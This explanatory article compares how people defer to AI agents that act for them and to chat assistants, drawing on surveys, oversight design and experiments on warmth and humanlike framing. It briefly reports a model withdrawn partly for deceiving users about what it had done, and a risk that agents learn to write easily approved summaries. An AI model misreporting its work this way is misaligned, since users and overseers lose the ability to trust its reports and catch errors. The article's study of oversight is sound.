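# How users defer to AI agents that act on their behalf, compared with chat assistants

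## How an agent that acts differs from a chat assistant

An AI agent takes actions on a person's behalf, such as sending messages, using websites or changing files. A chat assistant answers in text and leaves every action to the person who asked. Both usually run on a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to write fluently, and one product can work as either. ChatGPT became famous as a chat assistant, but since August 2026 it has also been able to send texts through Apple's Messages app on some Macs, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026).

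Users delegate to an agent when they give it a task and the authority to carry it out. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study of what goes wrong when people delegate, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out that instructions come in loose everyday language, so besides doing the work, the agent decides what the request means, which actions to take and how to describe them afterwards. Researchers on automation have argued for decades about how to divide control between people and machines, but the machines they studied mostly followed fixed workflows. An agent told to "sort this out with the client" has far more room to do something the user never wanted.

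Consumer agents of this kind are recent. Shortly before the planned launch of OpenAI's agent Operator in early 2025, Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* described the agents then available as mostly limited to monotonous work such as writing code or filing expense reports. By 2 December 2026, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company was offering ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide "dots", personal agents that work across a user's apps.

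Most people have not yet used an AI agent. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults in March for the research group Epoch AI. About half had used an AI service in the past week, and 9% of those users had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously. That is 4 to 5% of all adults, not counting anyone who had tried an agent but used no AI that week. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a June survey of 7,675 adults that put current use at 8%, but the public relations firm behind the survey did not disclose how it defined agents to respondents. By comparison, about half of US adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Both agent surveys predate the launch of dots in the autumn, so their figures are probably already too low.

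### One task, done twice

Suppose a client called Dana writes to ask a consultant to move Tuesday's call to later in the week and confirm the price she quoted.

With a chat assistant, the consultant pastes Dana's email into the chat and asks for a polite reply that offers Thursday at three. She copies the assistant's draft into her mail program, picks the recipient and presses send. Then she opens her calendar and drags the call to Thursday. If the draft gives the wrong price, she has a chance to notice before she sends it. If she already has something at three on Thursday, she sees the clash when she moves the call.

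A user types "answer Dana and move our call to later this week" to an agent. The agent reads her mail and calendar, picks a slot, writes to Dana, changes the event and tells the user it has finished. The agent might take the price from an old quote, write to the wrong Dana or get a time zone wrong. The user has up to seven chances to catch such an error.

A user can catch an ambiguity in her instruction while typing it, for example if she notices that two of her clients are called Dana. Some agents help by asking follow-up questions. *Safety and approvals*, the French company Mistral's guide to its agent Work, describes the agent asking about audience, scope or source before it starts any non-trivial task.

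In products with plan approval, the agent next lists the steps it proposes and waits for the user to accept or reject them. Work has no approval stage, so it starts immediately and the user sees a checklist fill up as it goes.

Agents also use permission prompts, which ask the user to allow or refuse a single action before the agent takes it. Before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something, Work stops and offers three buttons: Continue, Always allow and Decline. By default, ChatGPT shows the user the message and the recipients before it sends a text through Apple's app. How often prompts appear depends on settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* (2026) list options named "Always ask", "Any changes" and "Important actions". Under "Important actions", the default, ChatGPT reads from the user's apps freely and asks only before actions that could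 matter outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. The consultant then no longer chooses which steps warrant a question. If she presses Always allow in Work, she turns on auto-approve for that function, and Work stops asking about it for the rest of the session.

While the agent runs, a user can watch it live and press stop. Mistral warns that stopping comes with "no guarantee", because an action that has reached the outside system is effectively complete. Afterwards, the user can open the trace, a record of what the agent did. In Work, the trace shows each tool the agent called, with its input and output, so a patient user could discover, for example, that the agent took its price from an old quotation.

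Most people will rely on the agent's own final report to learn what it did, and that report can be false. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

The consultant's last chance to notice a mistake is when its consequences appear, such as when Dana writes back puzzled or nobody turns up on Thursday. By then the consultant has to repair the error. Some errors produce no visible sign, because if the agent quoted too low a price, for example, Dana may simply accept it.

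| Point | With the agent | With the chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Yes | Yes |
| Plan approval | In some products | No; the assistant takes no steps in the mail or calendar |
| Permission prompt | Before some actions, unless the user has turned it off | No; the user sends the message herself |
| Live watching | Yes, if she stays at the screen | No; the user performs the actions |
| Trace | Yes, if she opens it | No record of actions, since there are none |
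| Final report | Yes, in the agent's words | No; she has the draft itself |
| Consequence | Yes | Yes |

An agent offers more places to stop a mistake than a chat assistant does, but counting them seems to be the wrong way to judge which is safer. In chat, checking is part of the work, because users see a draft at least once as they copy, address and send it. They may only skim it, but avoiding it altogether takes some effort. With an agent, every check between the instruction and the consequence is extra work, and users can skip each one by clicking past it, changing a setting or leaving the room.

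Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed US adults. Workers said they used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits at most, but only 6% with no changes. The survey did not separate chat assistants from agents, and people may overstate their diligence, but the figures are consistent with users revising nearly all AI output, if only slightly.

The mistakes that users of agents miss may also be the most serious ones. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of agents about 23 kinds of failure, and participants considered the failures they rated as more severe harder to notice. Participants were rating scenarios, and the study did not test whether they would miss the errors in practice. Whether people defer more to agents because they don't review the work, or are more careful because the stakes are higher, is a separate question with arguments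 on each side.

### Trust and deference

Trust is a user's belief or feeling that the system will do what the user wants. Deference is the behaviour of letting the system's output or action stand without an independent check. Overreliance is deference to an output or action that is wrong.

Deference is often sensible. If the consultant lets ninety correct calendar changes through unread, she saves time. If she lets the ninety-first through and it concerns the wrong Dana, she has overrelied on the agent, even though she behaved in exactly the same way. Calibrated trust, which is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong, would have helped her. For example, if the agent handles routine replies almost perfectly but often gets time zones wrong, a user with calibrated trust lets the replies through unread and checks the calendar after every change. A user who half-trusts the agent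 with everything checks the replies too much and the calendar too little.

People can defer to an agent they don't trust. Suppose a researcher asks the consultant how far she trusts the agent with her email, on a scale from 1 to 7, and she answers 2. The same day, the agent shows her thirty permission prompts and she clicks Continue on all of them. Her answer was honest, but she was on the phone for half the prompts, the first ten had been fine, declining would have meant doing the job herself, and the prompt gave her no way to tell whether the price was current. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI engineers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe similar behavior among users of the company's coding agent. They write that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack the expertise, are tired, or both,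 but they give no figure for how often this happens.

Surveys of AI in general show the same gap between how people feel and what they do. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* summarises Census Bureau data from June 2025, in which 35% of US households used AI to find information and 14% of people trusted what it told them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 27% of Americans use AI every day, while fewer than one in ten would let it make final decisions unsupervised on matters such as hiring or parole. People can use AI without trusting it. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers survey, explains that they adopt it because it is useful, convenient or expected of them.

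Distrust does keep some people from using agents. The cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love an agent's help with email and bills but does not trust current products with his accounts. His low trust stops him before any permission prompt appears, but low trust has very little effect on what the consultant does, since she has already connected her mailbox.

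### Humanlike framing

Companies can present the same software as more or less like a person. Humanlike framing means giving it a name, a face or body, a voice, a personality, a warm tone, or a job title.

Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, have most of these. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* describes one that the journalist Casey Newton tested. It was named Kicker, looked like a blue cloud, and turned down a radio show's request that clashed with Newton's schedule. In CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likens giving work to a dot to giving it to an engineer or a chief of staff. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also calls them "an extension of you", which is a stranger idea because people do not usually supervise an extension of themselves.

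ChatGPT users can also choose the chat assistant's voice, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* explain, and adjust its warmth as a separate trait, according to *OpenAI introduces new ChatGPT controls to let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm*.

Fluent language is easy to confuse with framing, but the two are separate. Without its name, cloud and job title, Kicker could still write "I've moved your call with Dana to Thursday at three", as any colleague might. Chat assistants write just as well, so fluency cannot by itself explain why people would treat the two kinds of system differently. Warm tone is harder to classify because it consists of wording. But "All sorted, Dana is going to love Thursday!" and "Call with Dana moved to Thursday" are equally fluent and report the same change, and an experimenter can swap one for the other without changing the agent's actions.

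Products rarely allow such a clean comparison. Dots came with both plush characters and wide powers, so if their owners turned out to check less than users of plain ChatGPT, we couldn't tell which feature caused the difference.

### How researchers measure deference

Questionnaires are the cheapest method. YouGov found that 56% of Americans would not let an AI shop for them at all, and that another 24% would insist on approving every transaction. But these answers measure trust and intention, and people who insist on approving every transaction could still click Continue each time without checking. Users' memories are not much more reliable. Mittal and colleagues found that users' unprompted recollections were a poor guide to how common agent failures were, because people forgot many of them until they saw concrete scenarios.

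Experiments on chat assistants usually give participants AI advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong, then count how often their final answers repeat the mistakes. The main weakness of this method is that some participants would have made the same mistakes without the advice, and researchers can't identify them unless they also collect answers before showing it. The method also measures only answers, so it doesn't cover the actions an agent would go on to take.

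For agents, the nearest equivalent is how often users approve seeded errors, which are mistakes that researchers plant. For example, the agent proposes to email the wrong Dana, and the participant approves or refuses. Since the researchers know which actions are wrong, they can count overreliance directly, and they can compare approval of right and wrong actions to see whether the user tells them apart. But participants who know they are in a study may check actions more carefully than they would at home, or less carefully because no real client will get the email. Errors also tend to be more frequent in a laboratory, because a session with one mistake in a thousand steps would produce too little data. It is hard to say which way these conditions bias the results.

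Usage records cover real work at enormous scale and log every approval, refusal and interruption, but they seldom show whether an action was right or whether anyone read it. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are wrong. A user who reads everything and refuses exactly those 20 has an approval rate of 98%, while a user who reads nothing and approves everything has a rate of 100%. The approval rates differ by only two percentage points, even though the first user caught every error and the second caught none.

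## Reasons to expect more or less deference to an agent

Checking takes time, so a sensible user lets some of an agent's work through unread. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the agent has made an error, d is the chance that the check finds the error in time, L is the loss the user avoids by finding it, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose the consultant's time is worth $30 an hour and she needs 30 seconds to compare the agent's email to Dana with her price list. The check costs her $0.25. If 2% of the agent's emails contain a wrong price and she notices half of those errors, the check saves her an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × L, where L is the loss from a wrong price. If the mistake would lose her $20, the check saves $0.20 on average, so she is slightly better off skipping it. If the mistake would lose her $200, the check saves $2 on average, eight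 times its cost. She can therefore be right to check only the email with $200 at stake, even though the agent is equally reliable in both cases and she trusts it equally.

People do seem to make roughly this calculation when deciding whether to check an AI's answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked participants to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Across five studies with 731 people, participants overrelied less when a correct answer earned more money and when the AI's explanation was easier to understand. The researchers conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, and point out that people rarely pick a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss. However, the AI in the maze only gave advice, and an agent that acts changes all four terms.

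### What changes when the AI acts

The loss L is usually larger with an agent. The consultant can correct a wrong price in a draft, but once the agent has sent the price to a client, she may have to honor it.

An error is also more likely, because an agent takes many steps and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) model a task as a chain in which every step after the first error counts as wrong until the user finds the error. In such a chain, an agent that gets 98% of its steps right has a 45% chance of going wrong in a 30-step task. Real agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, so the true figure would be lower.

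Higher stakes and more errors give users reason to check agents more, but checking also takes more effort because it isn't part of the work the way it is in chat. When Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents, participants who saw a bad result typically went back to the start and read the history step by step.

Users can also check too late or check the wrong thing. If the consultant reads the agent's sent mail, she learns about the wrong price only after Dana has it. The most common error in Zhou and colleagues' sessions was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the action it took. In one case, the agent listed a click on July 4 as the start date of a trip, but the screenshot showed July 9, so a user who read only the list could not have caught the error.

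Better design can reduce the time it takes to supervise an agent. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents, sometimes with a single check at the end and sometimes with checks along the way, at points chosen using a model of how long checking and redoing would take. The intermediate checks cut the total time by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Extra checks can save time because a user who catches an error early has less history to search and fewer steps to redo.

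The inequality therefore gives different answers for different agent actions. Reading first is worthwhile when an action is high-stakes or irreversible, but not when it is low-stakes and reversible. ChatGPT's default setting, which asks only about important actions, follows roughly the same logic.

How much users defer also depends on who bears the loss. If the consultant is an employee and her firm absorbs $180 of a $200 mistake, her own L is back to $20. Checking is no longer worth it for her, although it clearly is for the firm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this formally, with a worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how hard to verify the result, and an employer with its own stake in the outcome. In the model, workers can check too little from the employer's point of view without being biased or wrong about the AI. Their best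 choice also changes abruptly, so a slight difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to verify and the other to delegate everything without checking. If real workplaces are like this, workers may start deferring suddenly rather than gradually.

Users also have to guess p, how often the AI errs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the time lost to a bad guess when an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten hours to fix if the worker misses it. A worker who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes of visible time per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who thinks it errs ten times more often than it does loses only about 7 minutes. The 33.5-minute loss applies when the AI is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, and the loss is smaller for more reliable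 systems.

However, deferring more to an AI as it improves is not necessarily a mistake. In Lijo's model, a worker who judges p correctly checks less as the AI improves. Until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile, she reduces her checking just enough that she misses the same number of errors per hundred tasks, so her work gets faster but no more accurate.

### Why users may check too little

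Automation complacency is failing to watch a system closely because it usually works. Automation bias is a tendency to follow a system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Most people who use an agent are in this situation, like the consultant who gives it Dana's email to get on with something else.

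A chat assistant can produce automation bias as easily as an agent can, because a wrong draft is also a suggestion that the user may accept. Complacency requires a process that runs while the user isn't watching, so it is a reason to expect more deference to agents than to chat assistants, especially from busy users whose agent has worked well so far.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how designers of process plants and aircraft cockpits automate whatever they can and leave the operator to step in when the automation fails. But people lose skills they don't use, so an operator who has only watched for months is out of practice when an unusual fault requires more skill than normal. Watching is also hard, since attention to a quiet display fades within about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing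 what they are.

Bainbridge also observed that people who control a process by hand notice odd readings in the part they are handling, but may miss changes elsewhere. This is why the consultant spots a calendar clash when she moves Dana's call herself. Bainbridge's argument implies that the more an agent does, and the better it does it, the worse its user will be at supervising it.

A user can also lose track of a task without losing any skill. Bainbridge described operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that preparation and must decide with very little information. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and permission prompts can put users in this position many times a day. If the agent has exchanged four messages with Dana and then asks whether to send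 a revised quotation, the consultant may know her own prices well but not know what Dana has agreed to. The consultant's approvals are likely to become less informed the longer the agent works alone.

The problem is milder for email than for a reactor, because the consultant can read the thread before she answers. But if reading it takes five minutes, that costs her $2.50 worth of time, and she may reasonably skip it for a small decision.

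Users may defer to an agent for social reasons. Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people's interactions with computers and other media are "fundamentally social and natural". Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, describe people who "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". Users might therefore not recheck an agent's work because doing so would feel distrustful, as it would with a competent colleague.

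Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tested part of this idea with 56 students. Each student ranked twelve items by their value for surviving in a desert, saw a computer's ranking, exchanged comments with the computer and then ranked the items again. The researchers told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. Separately, they put half on a "blue team" with a "blue computer". Students who shared an evaluation moved their rankings closer to the computer's and rated its information more highly, although it gave everyone identical comments. The team label had no effect. The computer generated its ranking mechanically from each student's own, for example by moving the second item to fifth, so the students were not responding to good advice.

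Delegation creates a shared outcome of this kind, because Dana will judge the consultant by what the agent sends. People may therefore defer more to an agent than to a chat assistant even if the agent has no name or face, and calling it a teammate may make little difference. But the study was small and tested only advice. A shared outcome also gives the user more to lose, which should make her more careful.

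It is also unclear whether people still respond to computers this way. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated a 1994 experiment in which students rated a computer tutor more kindly when they answered on the same computer than on an identical one next door. The 20 original participants gave average ratings of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Heyselaar's 132 participants averaged 5.7 on both. She suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new, though she notes her participants may have assumed the two computers were connected.

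*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* acknowledges the failed replication but argues that the theory should hold for chatbots because they are still emerging and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. If the effect depends on novelty, people should have a strong social response to agents now and a weaker one in a few years. The theory is therefore an unreliable basis for predicting how people will treat agents in the long run.

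### Why users may be more careful

An agent's actions have larger consequences than a draft, and the maze studies suggest that people check more when more is at stake. But participants in those studies knew what a correct answer was worth, while a user who faces thirty permission prompts may not realize which one has serious consequences.

People also dislike losing control. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Today's agents often let users interrupt, but six of the eight people Zhou and colleagues initially observed said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take over. Users who feel this way might watch more closely or take the task back.

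A bad experience can have a similar effect. Some people stop relying on an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, even if it still does better than they would. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if designers made it fail more often, which had been proposed as a way to keep them alert.

An agent's visible mistakes may damage trust more than a chat assistant's, since an angry client is more memorable than a bad draft. But some of an agent's errors leave no visible sign, so users can't react to them. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, could even lead users to replace an agent with one whose mistakes are harder to see.

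Humanlike design might also reduce trust. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* describes an argument from a paper in the Academy of Management Review. When an AI seems to think and choose for itself, people's trust depends more on the AI and less on its designer. They then feel betrayed if it fails them, and the prospect of betrayal makes them wary. A name, gender and voice can make an AI seem capable and benevolent, but the fear of betrayal may cancel or outweigh the gain in trust.

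An agent seems more autonomous than a chat assistant even without a name, so by this argument people should be warier of it from the start. However, the argument is a theoretical model and doesn't establish which effect is larger. It is also about trust, and people can defer to an agent they distrust, as the consultant did when she pressed Continue thirty times. If people hold a named agent responsible for its actions, its user may even feel less obliged to check them.

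Most of these reasons for caution affect whether someone delegates at all. Fear of betrayal, dislike of losing control or one embarrassing mistake could each persuade the consultant to keep the agent out of her mailbox. Complacency and loss of context arise only after she gives it access. The same person could be slow to adopt an agent and careless in supervising it, so widespread reluctance to use agents in a survey is weak evidence that users will check them carefully.

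### Whether supervising agents wears users down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users face so many approval requests that they stop paying attention to them. The agent also does the work that used to keep their judgment sharp, so they get worse at recognizing a bad plan when they do look.

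Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired users approve. They present the loop as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

The evidence cited for lost skill comes largely from other kinds of AI and automation. For example, it includes early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is closer to using a chat assistant. It also includes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. This shortcut is risky, but it does not show that the developers used to be better at checking. Agents could plausibly erode skills faster than chat assistants do, because chat users still read and edit drafts, but so far the argument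 relies mainly on analogy with older automation.

One objection is that careful oversight defeats the purpose of delegating. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants said that if it meant checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." The consultant example supports this objection, since she loses five cents every time she checks an email with only $20 at stake. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer.

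But this objection applies only to constant checking, which Mitchell and colleagues do not demand. They propose limits on what an agent may do without approval, reviews of related changes in batches, and automatic checks for anything that needs no human judgment. They also recommend that people regularly do some of their work without AI, take breaks, and rotate between tasks. An employer could organize all this more easily than someone who uses an agent to book restaurants, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

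Their argument also shows a gap in the inequality, which counts only the error a check might catch. Checking also gives the user practice, which helps her catch later errors, and shows her how reliable the agent is. Lijo calculates how much evidence a worker needs before she can stop checking. In the example with a ten-hour error, checking is no longer worthwhile once the AI is wrong less than 0.85% of the time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, the worker needs 352 audits in a row that find no mistakes.

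By the same method, the consultant would need about 120 clean audits before she stopped checking $20 emails, and about 1,200 for $200 emails. The audits would have to be thorough, because a 30-second look that misses half the errors is much weaker evidence. Checking the $20 emails may therefore be worthwhile at first, before she knows that the error rate is only 2%. If the company replaces the model behind the agent, she has to start counting again because the error rate may have changed.

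## Experiments on humanlike chat assistants

Experiments on chat assistants show how much a name, a face or a warm tone changes what people accept when they still take every action themselves. These experiments are a baseline for comparison with AI agents that act on users' behalf.

Earlier findings on humanlike cues were mixed. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) reports in its review that people trusted an investment chatbot more when it had more human features, and that research on robots generally points the same way. But gambling machines with human eyes seemed riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to people who felt powerful. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse, and a 2024 study in which warmth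 did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot. Most of these results concern feelings, and they don't show whether people accept more mistakes from a humanlike system.

### Warmth, checking and wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues measured both whether people checked a chatbot's answers and whether they agreed with them. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each participant got three right answers and three wrong ones. For example, on the question of which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the right answer was a tigress that hunted in Nepal and India, and the wrong one was the mosquito. Participants could ask the chatbot more, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other site, while a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

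The experiment randomly assigned participants to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral chatbot's answers, so the facts stayed the same. It opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Commercial products rarely allow such a clean comparison. However, participants rated even the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.8 out of 7, against 5.7 for the warm one, so the experiment compared a friendly chatbot with a very friendly one.

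Participants varied widely in how much they checked, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. Yet when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have checked with other AI tools instead of websites, but people also seem to think their checking is more selective than it is.

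Participants' general trust in chatbots was the best predictor of checking. More trusting participants visited fewer websites and fewer other AI tools, but sent more messages to the chatbot that had given the answer, in effect asking it to check its own work. Participants also visited websites more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Warmth made no detectable difference to checking.

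Participants also checked right and wrong answers about equally often, with no detectable difference. This was partly because the researchers chose questions on which chatbots make plausible mistakes, but those are the mistakes users most need to catch.

Checking the chatbot's answers didn't reliably help. Participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, possibly because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so participants who searched could easily find a page that repeated the mistake. People who consulted other AI tools scored higher, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual than on their other questions, so they may have been better at this kind of task to begin with.

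When the chatbot was wrong, warmth about doubled the odds that a participant agreed with it. Someone with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 58% chance of accepting it from the warm one. This difference is roughly as large as the one between a participant with average trust in chatbots and one whose trust was a standard deviation higher.

This is the most direct evidence here that a humanlike tone increases overreliance on a chat assistant, but it is not very firm. The estimated effect on agreement with the chatbot's right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree with the chatbot more whether or not it is right. Participants' accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong did not fall significantly, perhaps because those who rejected its answer still had two other wrong options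 to choose from. The analysis also adjusted for trust, which participants rated only after using the chatbot. If warmth increased their trust, that adjustment would have hidden part of warmth's effect.

Yazan and colleagues call the influence of warmth indirect because they found an effect on agreement with the chatbot but not on checking or accuracy. They suggest that when people's sources conflict, a friendly tone makes them more likely to side with the chatbot without noticing the tone's influence. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test each step of the explanation. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining their decisions, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

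### Why seeming more human may not increase trust

A warm tone is one kind of humanlike framing, and *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) varied several kinds together. The researchers recruited 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, to chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food.

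The researchers varied two groups of features separately, design and sociability. The design features were a human name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times. The sociability features included empathy, warmth and follow-up questions meant to build a relationship. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and used a factual tone.

Afterwards, each participant played a trust game with the AI. The participant started with 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send. The researchers tripled that amount, and the AI decided how many points to return. A participant who sent x points and got y back therefore finished with

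(100 − x) + y

If a participant sent 60 points, the AI received 180. The participant then ended with 130 points if the AI returned 90, or 40 if it returned nothing. Participants knew that the AI would try to maximize its own points, so they risked losing any points they sent.

Participants noticed the humanlike features, rating the most humanlike version 0.39 higher than the least humanlike one on a five-point scale of humanlikeness. They also sent it more messages, but they entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to both. The sample was large enough to rule out an average difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation, so this is much stronger evidence than an ordinary failure to find an effect.

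The average may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike features raised people's stated trust and their wish to use the AI again. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but without added sociability lowered both. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users, who are familiar with humanlike machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. But each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory.

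One reason features such as a name and an emoji did so little may be that fluent conversation already makes chatbots seem human. In a separate study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to the same model without any special humanlike design, and almost 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike. When asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when asked directly in a questionnaire.

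Reani and colleagues tested names and faces where more was at stake. They had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser was called either "David" or a bot code, had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, and wrote in a human or mechanical style. Participants then rated how human it seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky its recommendation was.

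The human writing style raised perceived humanness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, the photo by 0.20, and the name by less than 0.01. None of the three had a significant effect on trust. But participants who found the adviser more human trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust, which comes from a feeling of warmth and care.

Reani and colleagues interpret this to mean that design makes an AI seem human, which in turn builds trust. But they randomized the design, not participants' impressions. Someone who likes chatbots may rate one as both more human and more trustworthy, even if neither impression causes the other. The design accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how human the adviser seemed.

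Design may affect trust even though the experiment found no significant effect. The fully human version scored 0.57 points higher on humanness than the fully mechanical one, and each extra point of humanness was associated with 0.22 points more trust in competence. Even if that whole association were causal, the human version would gain only 0.57 × 0.22, or about 0.13 points of trust on a seven-point scale. With about 157 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference that small. Still, giving an assistant a name and a photo is unlikely to increase trust much.

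Trust may depend more on whether an AI seems competent than on whether it seems human. In the six-country experiment, humanlike features did not make the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think this is why trust did not rise. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment on warmth and personalization in which participants made a decision, talked to an AI and then decided again. Trust in the AI's competence was the only kind of trust measured that predicted whether participants relied on the AI.

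A human manner can even count against an adviser. Reani and colleagues found that, among participants who knew a lot about finance, those who saw the adviser as more human tended to see its recommendation as riskier. They suggest that emotional language can signal a lack of rigor. Participants who knew little about finance were more inclined to take humanness as a sign of competence, and those who trusted the adviser's competence saw less risk. If this pattern holds outside finance, a friendly chatbot could reassure the consultant about an unfamiliar tax rule but annoy her when it discusses her own prices.

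### When trust ratings predict behavior

Trust ratings can predict deference quite well. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms. For each patient, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and its stated confidence, and made a final choice. The doctor then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When they had first disagreed with the AI, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

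These doctors had seen how often the AI was right, and they rated it on the same task just before they had to decide again. A general question about trusting chatbots, asked after a chat about food, is much less closely related to any particular decision. Even for the doctors, the link between trusting the AI and changing their minds may not be entirely causal, since a doctor who doubts her own judgment may do both more often.

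The trust game has a different limitation, because the number of points people send mostly shows whether they expect the AI to share. Someone could believe everything a chatbot says about cooking and still expect it to keep the points. The game is still closer to delegation than a questionnaire is, since the participant hands over something valuable and the AI decides what to do with it.

Trust can also rise without changing a decision. Suppose the consultant sends the assistant's drafts unchecked whenever her trust is above 4 out of 7. If a warmer tone raises her trust from 5 to 6, the change would show up on a questionnaire, but she would behave the same way. A rise from 3.9 to 4.1 would make her stop checking, even though it would barely show up on the questionnaire.

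In *Personalized to Persuade*, participants' decisions before the conversation predicted their final decisions more than twice as strongly as their trust in the assistant's competence did. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, notes that someone may trust an AI highly because it agrees with them, without properly assessing its advice.

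### Comparing advice with action

To find out whether people defer more to agents, researchers would ideally assign the same task at random to an AI that only advises or one that acts, plant the same errors in both, and count how many of the errors users miss. Several studies come close, but none of those below does all of this.

In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students solved programming problems with two tools, in random order. GitHub Copilot suggested code and answered questions, but the students had to run the code themselves. OpenHands, a coding agent, could write files, run code and fix its own mistakes. Students solved 25% of the problems correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. When they succeeded, they spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent.

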